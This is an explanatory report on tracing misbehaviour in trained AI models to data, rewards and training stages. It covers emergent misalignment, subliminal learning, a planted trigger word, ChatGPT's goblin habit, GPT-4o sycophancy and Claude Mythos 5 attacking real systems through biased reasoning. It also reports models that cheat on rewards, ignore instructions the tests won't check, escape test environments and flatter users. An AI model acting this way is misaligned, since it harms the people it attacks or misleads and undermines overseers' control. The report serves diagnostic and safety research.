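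They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice and looked for features that became more active. The clearest example, found in Gemma 3 27B, normally responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Artificially raising this feature in a well-behaved copy of the model made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, which showed that the feature can cause the behaviour. The harmful fine-tuning made at most 35 percent of answers misaligned.

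To find out where such features came from, the researchers ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of coercion and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The four models' training data are private, so the researchers took the documents from the public Olmo 3 dataset, and nobody knows whether the models had trained on any of them. The researchers also did not remove any documents from pretraining, so the link between document and feature is only a correlation.

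As a partial test, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs made from the top documents:

| Source of the answers | Highest rate of misaligned answers | Incoherent answers at that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Web documents, lightly cleaned up | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| New answers by GPT-4o-mini, based on the same documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |

With new answers based on random documents, the rate was only 3.96 percent at the same training setting, so the content of the top documents contributed. But the human-written text mostly made the model incoherent. An investigator who found one of these villain stories in a training set would have a lead, but could not conclude that deleting it would have prevented the failure.

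*Concept Influence* also traces a concept instead of a single answer, but it tests its method by keeping the suspected examples instead of removing them. A language model judge gave Qwen2.5-7B an "evil" score of about 1 percent after fine-tuning on a full dataset of insecure code, and about 10 percent after fine-tuning on only a subset selected by influence. A group of examples can therefore have a strong effect that the rest of the dataset largely hides.

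### Are the estimates reliable on large networks?

Critics of influence functions argue that the approximations become inaccurate in large neural networks. Some of the results above support this, such as EK-FAC's poor results on emergent misalignment. TRAK also did much worse with more candidates. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it 300 wrong candidates per fact, as earlier studies had done, but 0.001 when the candidates were all 19.6 million sentences.

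Training data can also score highly for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being traced. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a link between two nonsense words in a small model and tested whether gradient methods could find the training steps responsible. Ranking the steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour, matched or beat the best method in two of three training runs. When the test was repeated on individual responses instead of whole steps, the results varied between runs with identical settings.

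The methods also disagree with each other, which is another reason for doubt. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned 35 models and used 12 methods to score 1,000 training documents for each model. They then tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Predictions were consistently more than 75 percent accurate only between methods of the same kind, such as two gradient methods. Between different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65 percent only when methods based on shared words were paired with methods based on embeddings.

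In individual cases, the researchers found that word-based methods often matched repeated instructions in the prompts. Gradient methods sometimes grouped safety refusals with statements about when a model's knowledge ends. Two rankings that barely agree can't both be close to the true effect of each document, but their level of agreement doesn't show which is better. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that a full account of influence may need several kinds of method.

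Defenders have several replies, including the narrower interpretation Grosse and colleagues adopted, which covers only small changes to the finished model. This interpretation is easier to defend, but an investigator usually wants to know what would have happened without the data.

Some of the errors also have known remedies. In Chang and colleagues' test on Wikipedia sentences, rescaling the gradients to equal length alone raised the mean reciprocal rank of a basic gradient method from 0.064 to 0.266. Rescaling also addresses part of Nautiyal's complaint about gradient size, though not the variation between runs.

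A method may also fail because it scores the wrong unit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a model with 160 million weights. Removing the top-ranked 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

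The document scores mixed the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and of odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored individual tokens, subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2 percent of the tokens. In models of up to a billion weights, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten with little loss of fluency.

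Matlin and colleagues conclude more broadly from cases like this that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation. A ranked list applies only to the training run it came from, but a property that explains the ranking, such as "the preferred response complies with a harmful request", can be tested on other datasets and turned into a filter that takes little compute. They also warn that a readable explanation may be wrong, because several properties of the same documents can produce the same scores, and that a successful data change doesn't prove the explanation behind it.

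Matlin and colleagues' paper reports no new experiments, and methods that need fewer resources are strong competitors. Goodfire's most effective change was to drop four sources, and a language model that read the examples beat every other method in Rosser and Lee's planted test. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if filters derived from attribution can't beat such alternatives on new data with the same total resources, including those used to find the explanation. Coalson and colleagues' filter has not yet met that standard, because they applied it only to the text they used to develop it.

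## What if the cause is a reward or a stage of training?

A pretraining or fine-tuning dataset exists before training begins, so an investigator can search it and rank its examples. Reinforcement learning has no such dataset, because the model generates the responses it learns from, called rollouts, during training. Even so, OpenAI traced an odd verbal habit in ChatGPT to one reward signal, mostly by counting words. Anthropic investigated much more serious behaviour in its model Claude Mythos 5 and found no definitive root cause.

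### How a model's own answers become training data

In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same prompt. A program scores them with the reward signal and compares each score with the rest of the group:

```
advantage of a response = (its reward − average reward in the group)
                          / standard deviation of rewards in the group
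```

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the shop trains its assistant on the question about the sale jacket, with a reward of 1 if the customer likes the answer and 0 otherwise. One of four answers promises a refund and gets 1. The other three explain that sale items are final and get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the promise has an advantage of 1.73 and each correct answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all four answers had promised a refund and scored 1, every advantage would be 0 and the group would not change the model.

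The effect of a rollout therefore depends on its text, its reward and the other responses in its group. An investigator who searched the rollouts for refund promises would find them whether training had encouraged or discouraged such promises. The definition of the reward might not mention refunds.

Leaving out a rollout also changes the later ones. Without the refund promise, the model would be slightly different after that step and would write different answers in the next, which would change it further. *RL-IF* (2026) defines a rollout's influence as the effect of leaving it out, followed over several rounds of training. It splits this influence into an optimisation effect, on how the model learns from a given set of rollouts, and a sampling effect, on which rollouts the model writes next. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier method that measures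 influence only within a single round, so it doesn't include the effect on later rollouts.

Both works improve training by using their scores to discard harmful rollouts, as does *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026). This filtering can be useful even if the scores are too rough to explain a particular complaint.

### BehaviorTrace

Nautiyal's experiment with two nonsense words used BehaviorTrace, testing software released in October 2026. The planted behaviour was to write "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". Nautiyal first fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on ten examples that paired the two words, so that it would sometimes produce QZXBT. Nautiyal then trained the model with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using four prompts per step and four responses per prompt. During the first 200 steps, Nautiyal picked about half of the responses at random and gave a bonus of 8 to any of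 these that contained QZXBT.

The rollouts that earned the bonus, about 9 percent of the total, are the ground truth. In a closely matched earlier experiment, in which the bonus was available throughout training, Nautiyal retrained the model without the rewarded rollouts. QZXBT became less common by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three training runs, while leaving out the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. The rewarded rollouts were therefore a cause, although in one run the model still wrote QZXBT for about 65 percent of the test prompts without them, because of the ten fine-tuning examples.

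Nautiyal then ranked the rollouts with several attribution methods. This table gives the share of top-ranked rollouts that had earned the bonus, as a range over three training runs:

| Ranking | Over all 1,000 steps | Among early steps only |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between a rollout's gradient and the behaviour's | 38.3–42.1% | 45.1–47.3% |
| Gradient size alone | 38.5–42.2% | 45.0–46.6% |
| Random order | 8.1–10.0% | 44.3–47.6% |
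| Best possible with one gradient per step | 55.1–58.2% | 55.1–58.2% |

Over the whole of training, the similarity method and gradient size both did more than four times as well as chance, but among the early steps neither clearly beat a random order. This is because, under the formula for the advantage, a group changes the model only if its rewards differ. The bonus made them differ, so the steps with the bonus tended to have large gradients. Both methods found the steps at which the model was learning, but not the responses that taught it to write QZXBT. They could hardly have picked out those responses, because the software stored one gradient for all 16 rollouts in a step.

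Nautiyal next calculated a separate gradient for each response, using the model from step 100. The training logs contained only hashes (short codes computed from the text), so the model had to generate new responses. Between 82 and 93 percent of these contained QZXBT, so a response without it was unusual for this model. Ranking responses by the probability the model assigned them worked at least as well as any gradient method.

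After a correction for this, gradient direction scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, and gradient size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. Guessing would score 0.5. When the model from the second run generated a new set of responses, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, too close to 0.5 to distinguish from guessing. Someone who ran the test only once could have concluded either that direction does better than guessing or that there is no sign it does.

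One result did hold in all three runs. The gradient for the QZXBT tokens alone had a cosine similarity of between 0.11 and 0.30 with a target built from real responses containing the word. The similarity was close to zero or negative with an artificial target, in which QZXBT came at the start of the reply. For the jacket complaint, this suggests measuring the words "60 days" within the assistant's logged answer instead of in an invented one. Nautiyal calls the result a lead, not yet a validated method.

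Because of a bug, an early version of the attribution software kept only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient. Those entries covered about 43 of the tokens in the model's vocabulary and neither nonsense word, so the results were meaningless even though the program ran normally.

BehaviorTrace covers one small model, one training algorithm and one planted word. The case is unusually easy, because searching the responses for "QZXBT" and checking their rewards would identify nearly all the ground truth. Gradient methods would be more useful for behaviour with no characteristic wording, but the experiment doesn't show how well they would work on it.

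### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

A word search was enough to start OpenAI's investigation of a real habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that in November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Since the release, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming.

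The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later. This time OpenAI found that the words were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt describing "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as without it. A general internet trend would have affected the personalities more evenly.

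The system prompt explained some of the playfulness. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to follow personality instructions. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to help compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

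This comparison holds the task constant, but responses that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the goblins. That makes little difference to the model's training, because reinforcement learning makes the whole response more likely, including the goblins.

Goblins also appeared in conversations without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked samples with and without the prompt over the course of training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. The habit had apparently spread to conversations without the prompt. Later training could then strengthen it, because OpenAI trains models partly on text that earlier models wrote. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as suspiciously many mentions of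 raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone traced the problem to that reward, which had been used on earlier models. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's first fix for GPT-5.5 was to add an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress the mentions.

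Software engineers would find much of this familiar. Comparing releases is a coarse form of bisection. Splitting conversations by personality resembles Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code users with API customers. Searching the fine-tuning data for "goblin" is simple word matching.

The reward was harder to check than code would have been. An engineer can often read a suspicious function and work out what it does with a given input. But a reward for playful style can favour goblins without mentioning them, so OpenAI had to discover the preference from thousands of scores. The evidence in its account is a series of correlations that fit together well, with no counterfactual test such as retraining the same model without the reward. Because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, a later model with fewer goblins would not show how much each change had contributed.

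The investigation depended heavily on having a distinctive word. A program can count "goblin" exactly in customers' conversations, rollouts and fine-tuning data, and compare the counts across models. Users originally complained that the model was overfamiliar. A language model could rate answers for overfamiliarity, but its errors might hide a small change. Even the uses of a distinctive word need some checking. OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs, for example, were legitimate.

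Anthropic caught another habit early in much the same way. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed in February that Claude Mythos Preview, then still in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks that had no reviewer. The likely source was a set of other training tasks that did mention one. Anthropic changed those tasks and went back to a checkpoint from before the habit, losing three days of training.

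### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Flattery has no such giveaway word. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The company finished releasing it on a Friday and had seen by Sunday that something was wrong. The timing made the update the likely source almost at once, but finding the cause within the update was much harder.

OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, OpenAI suspected a combination of changes, including some involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

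An invented example shows how changes can pass separate tests and still fail in combination. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 2 points higher:

| Reward signals in use | Honest answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Primary only | +3 |
| Primary and first new signal | +1 |
| Primary and second new signal | +1 |
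| All three | −1 |

If engineers add only one new signal at a time, honest answers still earn the higher reward. If they start from the faulty combination instead, removing either signal repairs the fault, so both are counterfactual causes. Blaming only the thumbs-up signal would be a mistake, even if it seemed the most obvious cause. In OpenAI's case, some of the other changes were not rewards.

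Testing the combined model did not reveal the problem either. Its scores on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, as did the results of a small user trial. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. Those results depended partly on users' approval, so they had the same weakness as the new reward.

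Tracing the problem to individual examples might not have helped much. Nautiyal cites a study by Blank and colleagues in which sycophancy was so widespread in a preference dataset that filtering it out with a probe would have removed much of the data.

### The search for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning

In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems during a security exercise that was supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic first diagnosed something close to an ordinary operational failure. A configuration error had left the exercise connected to the internet, and Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The evidence for this belief was that Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

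By 9 September, Anthropic had tested the explanation and revised it. Researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, then restarted the model from points in the recorded run. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, these edits should have made the model more cautious. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the attack partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

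Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reached a similar conclusion about a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. As they added more evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 pieces of added evidence. The researchers suggest that safety training may have affected the model's answers to direct questions more than its behaviour in long tasks. They did not try to confirm this, which would have required detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

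Anthropic has that information, and it looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in three ways. It ran each of its recent models 60 times in simulated scenarios designed to provoke such reasoning, and a language model scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. It used classifiers to find milder cases in the models' reinforcement learning, for example a model that breaks an instruction because "the tests won't check this". It also looked for cases in which a model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These occurred mainly in certain tasks that involved using a computer or a website:

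| Model | Average score in scenarios | Mild cases late in training | "Simulated" excuse in certain tasks, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 2.4 | 2.1% | 0.081% |
| Mythos 5 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.14% |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 | 2.7% | 0.21% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.5% | 0.022% |

Neither kind of training record predicts the scores. Mythos 5 scored worst of these four models in the scenarios but had the lowest rate of mild cases. Opus 5 had the highest rates in both training columns and one of the best scores. The mix of tasks differed between models, so the comparison is rough. Most models older than these four scored worse than Mythos 5, averaging between about 4.5 and 5.9.

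Part of the improvement in the newest models may be an effect of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that a still newer model, Opus 5.5, attacked less in their own scenarios partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test.

Anthropic also checked whether the behaviour grew during training, as it should if the reward directly encouraged it. In Mythos 5, mild cases fell from 3.4 percent of episodes early in training to 2.0 percent late in training, and the "simulated" excuse fell from 0.65 to 0.14 percent in the relevant tasks. Anthropic concludes that its training tasks do not appear to directly encourage biased reasoning.

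This is weaker evidence than OpenAI had about the goblins. OpenAI compared the rewards for responses with and without the creature words on the same task. A similar comparison here would show whether episodes with biased reasoning earned higher rewards than other attempts at the same task. Anthropic published only how often the reasoning occurred. The overall rate fell, but some tasks could still have rewarded the reasoning while others discouraged it.

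One of several remaining hypotheses is that Mythos 5 had too little training in respecting limits. Anthropic had developed some tasks to teach this, including impossible ones that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and another without them. Anthropic released the version without them, which employees found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs.

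It later compared Mythos 5 with another branch of the same training run that had more of these tasks:

| Model | Average biased reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 |
| Branch with more alignment tasks | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |

This is the closest thing to a counterfactual test in the investigation, and it led Anthropic to call the removal of the tasks a mistake. But the shared checkpoint already scored 5.2, and both branches then improved. The missing tasks can help explain why the behaviour persisted in the released model, but not where it came from.

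Flawed training tasks are another possible cause. In April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its reinforcement learning environments (tasks together with the software that runs and scores them) for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. To test the effects of such flaws, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. This shows that such training can produce reckless attacks, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. In one simulated attack scenario described in September, a model trained to cheat attacked in 38 percent of runs, while Mythos 5 and seven other ordinary Claude models never did.

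The third possibility is that the model learned to assume it was in a simulation. Many training tasks use mock websites and applications, where that assumption is correct. Some of these tasks were faulty and could no longer be solved as intended. Mythos 5 sometimes responded by guessing passwords or inventing data, on the grounds that nothing was real. Such cases made up only about 0.025 percent of its training episodes. Other Claude models also trained on simulated tasks, so this alone would not explain why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5.

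Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the reviewers worked only from the company's August report, without that access.

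## Where does the match between a report and a single component break down?

Matching a report to a single component breaks down when many components share the cause, or when the responsible component has no visible connection with the failure. Both happen in ordinary software, but trained models make them much more likely. Bug tracing relies on four properties that code usually has, and models have them to a lesser degree or not at all:

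| Property | Ordinary code | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Names describe function | A function called `get_discount` probably handles discounts | Weights have no names, and the data behind a behaviour may look unrelated to it |
| A fault sits in few places | Most bugs involve one or two files | Hundreds of similar examples can share the effect |
| A change can be undone alone | An engineer can revert one commit | Leaving out data means retraining, which also changes other behaviour |
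| A rerun is cheap and repeatable | Often minutes, usually with the same result | Up to weeks, with a somewhat different result each time |

### Data that doesn't resemble the failure

A model's weights have no names to match against a report, so an investigator has to search the training data instead. Text matching finds the data behind a behaviour only if the data resembles the behaviour, and two discoveries published in 2025 show that it may not.

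Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. For example, they gave a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then took a copy of the original model without the owl prompt, the "student", and fine-tuned it on the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often chose the owl.

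Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment on open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Each student trained on 10,000 lists, and control students trained on lists from a teacher with no special prompt. In one case, the teacher's prompt expressed a love of Donald Trump, and the student named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. But the effect varied a lot. One of the three models showed almost none, and some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

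A complaint that "the chatbot keeps going on about owls" shares no words with the number list "654, 823, 571", and an embedding model would find no related meaning. Even a classifier that van der Weijden and colleagues trained to tell the teacher's lists from control lists scored only 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. Knowing which model wrote the lists and what its prompt was would help more, but the lists don't contain that information.

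Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, with the "rank" setting how many. In their tests, the effect was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, adjusted the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the effect grew steadily as the rank fell. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning could also pass on the trait, but it needed far more lists.

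The choice of rank is therefore a counterfactual cause of the cat obsession, although it has nothing to do with cats.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that traits can also pass between models with different starting weights and training data, though usually much more weakly. Artificial lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Part of the signal can therefore be in simple frequencies, which an investigator could count and compare with those in control lists, if control lists were available.

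The other discovery, emergent misalignment, is less extreme, because the training data does contain something bad. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained insecure code and did not warn the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did neither. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 percent on eight questions that the researchers had selected after seeing interesting results, but 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

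Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

Text matching fails here too, because nothing in a user's complaint that the assistant recommended robbing a bank points to a line of Python that lets anyone change a file. Comparing gradients can sometimes reveal the connection. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones with those of a misaligned model's harmful answers. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 60 percent of the time for one model and 87 percent for another. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the first result is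 weak. The researchers also knew in advance which dataset to search.

The failure can also be hard to reproduce. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless conversations gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. When the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3 percent. An engineer who repeats a user's question but leaves out the formatting instruction might conclude that the model is fine.

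### A hundred examples with no single culprit

Suppose the shop's fine-tuning data contains 100 similar conversations containing refund promises, and the assistant promises refunds as long as at least 50 of them remain. Removing any one conversation then has no effect on the behaviour, but removing 51 ends it.

Let v be 1 if the assistant promises refunds and 0 if it doesn't. The leave-one-out value of each conversation is:

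```
v(all 100) − v(the other 99) = 1 − 1 = 0
```

A method that estimated leave-one-out effects perfectly would give each of the 100 conversations a score of zero, although together they are the whole cause of the failure.

Shapley values, which can also divide credit among the steps of an agent's run, give a different answer. Imagine adding the conversations one at a time in a random order. The first 49 change nothing, the 50th starts the refund promises, and the rest change nothing. Each conversation is equally likely to be the 50th:

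```
Shapley value = chance of being 50th in a random order = 1/100
```

The 100 values add up to 1, the whole effect. *Data Shapley* (2019) argues that this is a fair way to divide credit among training data. For instance, two examples that always contribute equally should get equal values, and an example that never makes a difference should get zero.

Leave-one-out is the right measure for an engineer who wants to know whether deleting one conversation will fix the problem, and here it shows that it won't. Shapley values are better for dividing responsibility, for example among the people who wrote the conversations, but they are a poor guide to repairs. Suppose one supplier wrote 60 of the conversations and another wrote 40, so that their Shapley shares are 60 and 40 percent. Dropping the larger supplier still ends the behaviour, while dropping the smaller one has no effect. If the shop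 treats each supplier as a single unit and recalculates the values, the larger one gets 100 percent and the smaller one gets zero.

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) derives the same pattern for data in which any one of several similar examples is enough. If any one of fifty copies of the shop's old returns page could have taught the model the 60 days, each copy's Shapley value is 1/50 of the effect, and a ranked list would order them arbitrarily.

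Real data can be nearly this redundant. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time after training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Training on a random 5 percent, or 295 examples, produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set, while training on 1 percent did not. The dataset therefore contained roughly twenty separate batches, each of which could probably have caused the failure alone.

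The examples were not completely interchangeable. Removing the fifth that influence functions ranked highest lowered the rate to about 40 percent, so attribution found something that random removal missed, but it did not find a small group of examples that explained the failure.

There can also be a threshold, as in the refund example. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was wrong, or when 75 percent of the code was insecure. But the threshold depends on how researchers test the model. Wang and colleagues asked ordinary questions. When Dubiński and colleagues used prompts that resembled the training data, they found plenty of misalignment at 20 percent insecure code.

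### Undoing one change

Training adjusts all the weights together, so the effect of one training example can't be undone the way a version control system can undo an old commit while keeping later ones that don't conflict with the change. Sculley and colleagues call this problem entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything", in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*.

A very small model shows how it works. Suppose the shop predicts extra delivery days by adding one number if a parcel is heavy and another if it is going abroad. It trains the model on three parcels:

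| Heavy | Abroad | Extra days |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 |

The best fit adds one day for "heavy" and one for "abroad". When the shop removes "heavy" and retrains the model, the number for "abroad" rises to 1.5, which minimises the squared error on the three parcels. The prediction for a light parcel going abroad therefore rises from 1 day to 1.5, although "heavy" never applied to it. If the shop had written the same rules as code, deleting the line about heavy parcels would not have changed the predictions for light ones.

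In large models, removing harmful training data can increase misalignment. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20 percent of the bad career advice with the lowest influence scores, misalignment rose from 45 to almost 55 percent.

Developers often train a faulty model further instead of reverting the change that caused the fault. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1 percent, and fine-tuning it on 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5 percent. The health advice counts as the location of the fix, in the sense used for bugs, but developers could learn almost nothing from it about the origin of the misalignment, which was insecure code.

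Such repairs can also be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models then passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with cues from the insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first seemed to repair a model with only 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid repair disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths.

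### Retraining is expensive and noisy

A counterfactual test on training data compares two training runs, but even runs on identical data differ because of random choices, which developers control with a number called a seed. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the result of a run as:

```
result of one run = average result over many runs + noise from this run
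```

Noise in training can determine whether a failure appears at all. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. Two models developed emergent misalignment with both seeds, and three with only one. Comparison with models trained on secure code shows that the insecure code was a cause in those three, but the seed was also a cause. Engineers cannot usefully repair a seed, because a different one might avoid this failure and produce another.

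Testing the finished model more thoroughly doesn't reveal how much results vary with the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed caused about twice as much variance as the limited number of test questions did.

Controlling some of the randomness in training may not reduce the variation between runs by much. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0082 between runs, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that in image classifiers trained for a long time, varying one source of randomness caused as much variation as varying all three.

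Suppose removing a web page changed that loss by 0.001, which would be a lot for one page. If engineers trained n models with the page and n without it, the difference between the two average losses would have a standard error of 0.0082 × √(2/n). They would need about 540 runs of each version for the change to be twice the standard error.

Using the same seeds for both versions can reduce the noise, but the test is still far more expensive than reverting a commit and rebuilding the shop's checkout, which might take ten minutes. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 that each left out a different example, a total of 2,550 runs of GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. The largest Olmo 3 model cost 2.75 million dollars to train, so repeating the experiment with it would cost about 7 billion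 dollars.

Attribution scores avoid most of this retraining, but they vary too. *f-INE* (2025) warns that data which seems unimportant in one run may matter in the next. In the bad-advice experiments, influence scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. A company that replaces its model would have to trace the failure again.

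Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes little enough compute to be repeated. Paulo and colleagues, for example, retrained their model 12 times for each set of examples they removed.

### Is ordinary software so different?

This comparison is a little unfair to models, because software often lacks the four properties too. The shop's overcharging began in another company's library, Anthropic's compiler bug was intermittent, faults in Claude Code overlapped, and many issues take several commits to fix.

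Engineers can separate such faults by running one function with a fixed input, or by swapping one library and keeping everything else the same. A model's weights have no comparable boundaries, so faults in a model are much harder to separate.

It is more practical to trace failures to something larger than a single training example, such as a dataset. Nobody knows which list of numbers taught a student model to prefer owls, and perhaps no single list did. But comparison with control students, which trained on lists from an ordinary teacher, leaves little doubt that the dataset was responsible. Comparing models trained on secure and insecure code identifies the dataset behind emergent misalignment in the same way. Both comparisons work even if the data doesn't resemble the failure.

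Removing a large group of training examples can help even when nobody knows what is wrong with them. Reddy and colleagues ranked all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. Training models without the top fifth lowered the success rate of one kind of attack by up to 22 percent. The removed data included failed attempts to use tools and arithmetic word problems, which a person looking for unsafe text would be unlikely to pick out.

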